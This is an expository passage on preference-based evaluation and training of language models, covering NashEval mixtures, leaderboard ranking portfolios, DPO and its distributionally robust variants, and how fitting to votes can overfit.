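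The correction would fail if the predictor had memorised the votes. Each prediction would then equal the result, so the difference $Z - \hat\mu$ would be zero and the error would go undetected. NashEval avoids this with cross-fitting, predicting each vote with a model fitted to other votes. Finally, it trains a network to turn a prompt into a mixture, using a loss that measures how much the best opponent could gain.

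Ma and colleagues tested this on RouterBench, a collection of benchmark questions with answers from many language models. They used ten models, 8,242 prompts for training and 500 unseen prompts for testing. The votes came from benchmark scores and an AI judge, not from people. The model that scored higher on a question won. If both failed, they tied, and if both succeeded, the AI judge chose. A second test used five simulated highway drivers, with votes from three artificial judges who valued speed and safety differently.

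The next table shows their results as worst-opponent win rates, where a tie counts as half a win. The opponent can choose a different model for each prompt or driving situation.

| Method | RouterBench | Highway driving |
|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| NashEval without the correction | 30.1% | 46.6% |
| Best model for each context by Bradley–Terry, with the correction | 30.3% | 45.1% |
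| One maximal lottery for all contexts | 28.9% | 44.8% |
| One robust lottery for all contexts | 28.9% | 44.8% |

Adapting to the context gained about 2 points over a single lottery in both tests. On RouterBench, a Bradley–Terry ranking for each prompt achieved most of that gain without any mixing. An uncorrected version of that ranking beat NashEval by 0.014 in direct comparisons there, despite the claim in the study's text that NashEval beat every competitor. The case for mixtures is stronger in the driving test, where about a third of the situations produced cycles.

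The RouterBench scores are low partly because the test is demanding. The opponent picks its model after seeing the test votes, and each margin comes from a benchmark score or only three AI judges, so some of the opponent's advantage is luck, as with the test shortfall described earlier.

The robust lottery matched the plain one to three decimal places. Its main radius came from the formula of Khalaf and colleagues, which gives a value between about 0.045 and 0.065 for two to ten groups. A radius this small may have left the mixture unchanged. Ma and colleagues also list nine other radius settings from 0 to 1, but their main comparison includes only one robust result. That comparison also has no scores on the training prompts, so it doesn't measure how the train–test gap changes with the radius ρ.

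They then applied NashEval to 17,480 human votes on 15 models from LMArena. Nobody knows the right mixture for each kind of prompt, so they could not test accuracy here. They compared NashEval's mixtures with lotteries fitted to the votes in each subgroup. For English prompts with detailed instructions but no code or mathematics, NashEval gave about 43% each to DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the lottery fitted to that subgroup gave 58% to GPT-4.1.

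It is hard to say which is better. To be displayed, a subgroup needed at least 100 votes, covering at least 94 of the 105 pairs of models. If votes fell on pairs at random, it would typically take about 240 votes to cover that many pairs, which is little more than two per pair. Lotteries fitted to so few votes would differ widely between subgroups even if everyone had the same preferences.

### Five rankings that cover 96% of votes

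A leaderboard could publish a few rankings for different kinds of users, instead of one mixture per prompt. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, using 89,193 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted 389 Bradley–Terry rankings to groups defined by language, language family and task, leaving out groups with fewer than 50 votes. They then looked for a small set of rankings, called a portfolio, that explains as many votes as possible.

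A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough probability, and a portfolio covers a vote if at least one of its rankings does. The simplest search is a greedy one, which picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most votes not yet covered, and so on. Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, while the single global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold.

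The measure is far too generous for this to be strong evidence that users fall into a few groups with different tastes. Any ranking that gives each model at least an 80% chance of beating the next one down, together with the same ranking reversed, would cover 100% of the decisive votes at the 80% threshold, because the winner of each vote is above the loser in one of the two. This pair of rankings uses no information about the models.

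Moondra and colleagues restrict the portfolio to rankings fitted to real groups, but these rankings can still overfit the votes. A group with 50 votes has fewer votes than there are models, so a Bradley–Terry model can fit most of them with extreme scores, whether or not the votes reflect lasting preferences. They treat the wide spread of scores within language groups as a sign of agreement, but small samples also produce wide spreads. Random groups had narrower spreads than language groups, which would be good evidence of real differences if the random groups were equally small.

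The coverage figures come from the votes used for fitting, so they don't show how well the portfolio would work for new users. A fair test would choose a ranking for each held-out vote based on the vote's language and task, before looking at which model won. Choosing it afterwards would score the portfolio by whichever ranking best fit the vote. The test would then compare the portfolio's log loss with that of the global ranking.

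The same caution applies to the study's portfolio of six language models, which reportedly covers twice as many votes as the top six models in the global ranking. Each vote compares only two models, so the coverage figure depends on inferring what the voter would think of the others from the rankings that explain that one vote.

### Language models that learn from votes

Companies also use preferences to train language models. Researchers call the trained model a policy, because it gives a probability to every possible response. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, each training example contains a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The loss for the example is

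$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the policy needs to move to express a preference. The loss keeps falling as the policy makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If each prompt appears only once, nothing in the data limits this, even when the vote was close to a coin toss.

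Suppose each prompt has two answers, 60% of people prefer one and 40% prefer the other, and the training data contain one vote per prompt. A policy with enough parameters can memorise which answer won each vote. The table compares this policy with one that has learned which answers most people prefer. The fresh votes in the table come from other people judging the same answers.

| Policy | Agrees with fitted votes | Agrees with fresh votes | Log loss on fresh votes |
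|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the majority's answer a 60% chance of winning | 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Gives the recorded winner a 99% chance | 100% | 52% | 2.22 |
| Gives both answers a 50% chance | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |

The memorised answers match a fresh vote only if both voters were in the majority or both in the minority, which happens 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The policy is nearly perfect on the fitted votes, but because it is so confident, its log loss on fresh votes is much worse than if it had given every answer a 50% chance. Real training usually stops well before this extreme.

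A robustness radius can have very different effects on these policies. A radius of ρ lets an adversary move up to a share ρ of the weight from some training votes to others. If the policy can learn only one number, the chance that the majority's answer wins, the adversary shifts weight to the minority's votes. At ρ = 0.05, the policy's best response is to lower its prediction from 60% to 55%, so the radius makes the policy more cautious.

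The policy that memorised every vote has the same small loss on all of them, so reweighting the votes has no effect and its train–test gap stays at 48 points for every ρ. Reweighting can protect a policy from overfitting only if some training examples still have a higher loss than others.

Researchers have proposed several robust versions of DPO. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives more weight to groups of people whose preferences the policy fits poorly. In its experiments, this improved results for the worst-served groups. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) protects against a range of preference distributions around the training data, defined by Wasserstein distance or Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Kullback–Leibler version reweights the training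 examples. The Wasserstein version can also alter them, so it can still have an effect when the policy has memorised the originals.

Xu and colleagues found that both versions did better than ordinary DPO when preferences changed after training. This is evidence about changing voters, but it doesn't measure overfitting within one population. No published experiment seems to plot a language model's train–test gap on preferences against the radius.

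### When robust training failed

The gap would not necessarily shrink, as an older result shows. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) trained large networks to minimise the loss of whichever group had the highest loss, which resembles a robust lottery at ρ = 1. The networks fitted every group's training data almost perfectly but still did badly on new examples from some groups.

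One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with groups defined by hair colour and gender. With ordinary settings, accuracy on new photographs in the worst group was about 41%, whether or not training used the robust objective. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, it was about 87% with the robust objective and 38% with ordinary training. The robust objective needed the penalty because, without it, no group had enough training error left to influence the network.

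A mixture over 23 models can't memorise votes in this way. It does not see the prompts or the answers, only which models competed. If one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, no mixture can satisfy both. The 29,700 LMArena fitting votes amount to about 1,350 for each of its 22 free probabilities. A network with a billion parameters trained on the same votes would have more than 33,000 parameters per vote. (Counting parameters gives only a rough idea of how easily a model overfits, but a difference this large matters.)

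The mixture also faces a trade-off between groups that a large network can avoid during training. On LMArena, raising the lowest language scores meant lowering the highest. This trade-off let the adversary influence the mixture, so changing ρ had an effect without any extra penalty.

So the failure of robust training in large networks is not evidence that robust lotteries fail too. For the same reason, the smaller gap that Khalaf and colleagues measured for mixtures is weak evidence of how a radius would affect a language model trained on votes. NashEval shares features with both cases. Its output is a mixture, but it predicts margins from prompts with flexible models, which can memorise votes unless something like cross-fitting prevents it.
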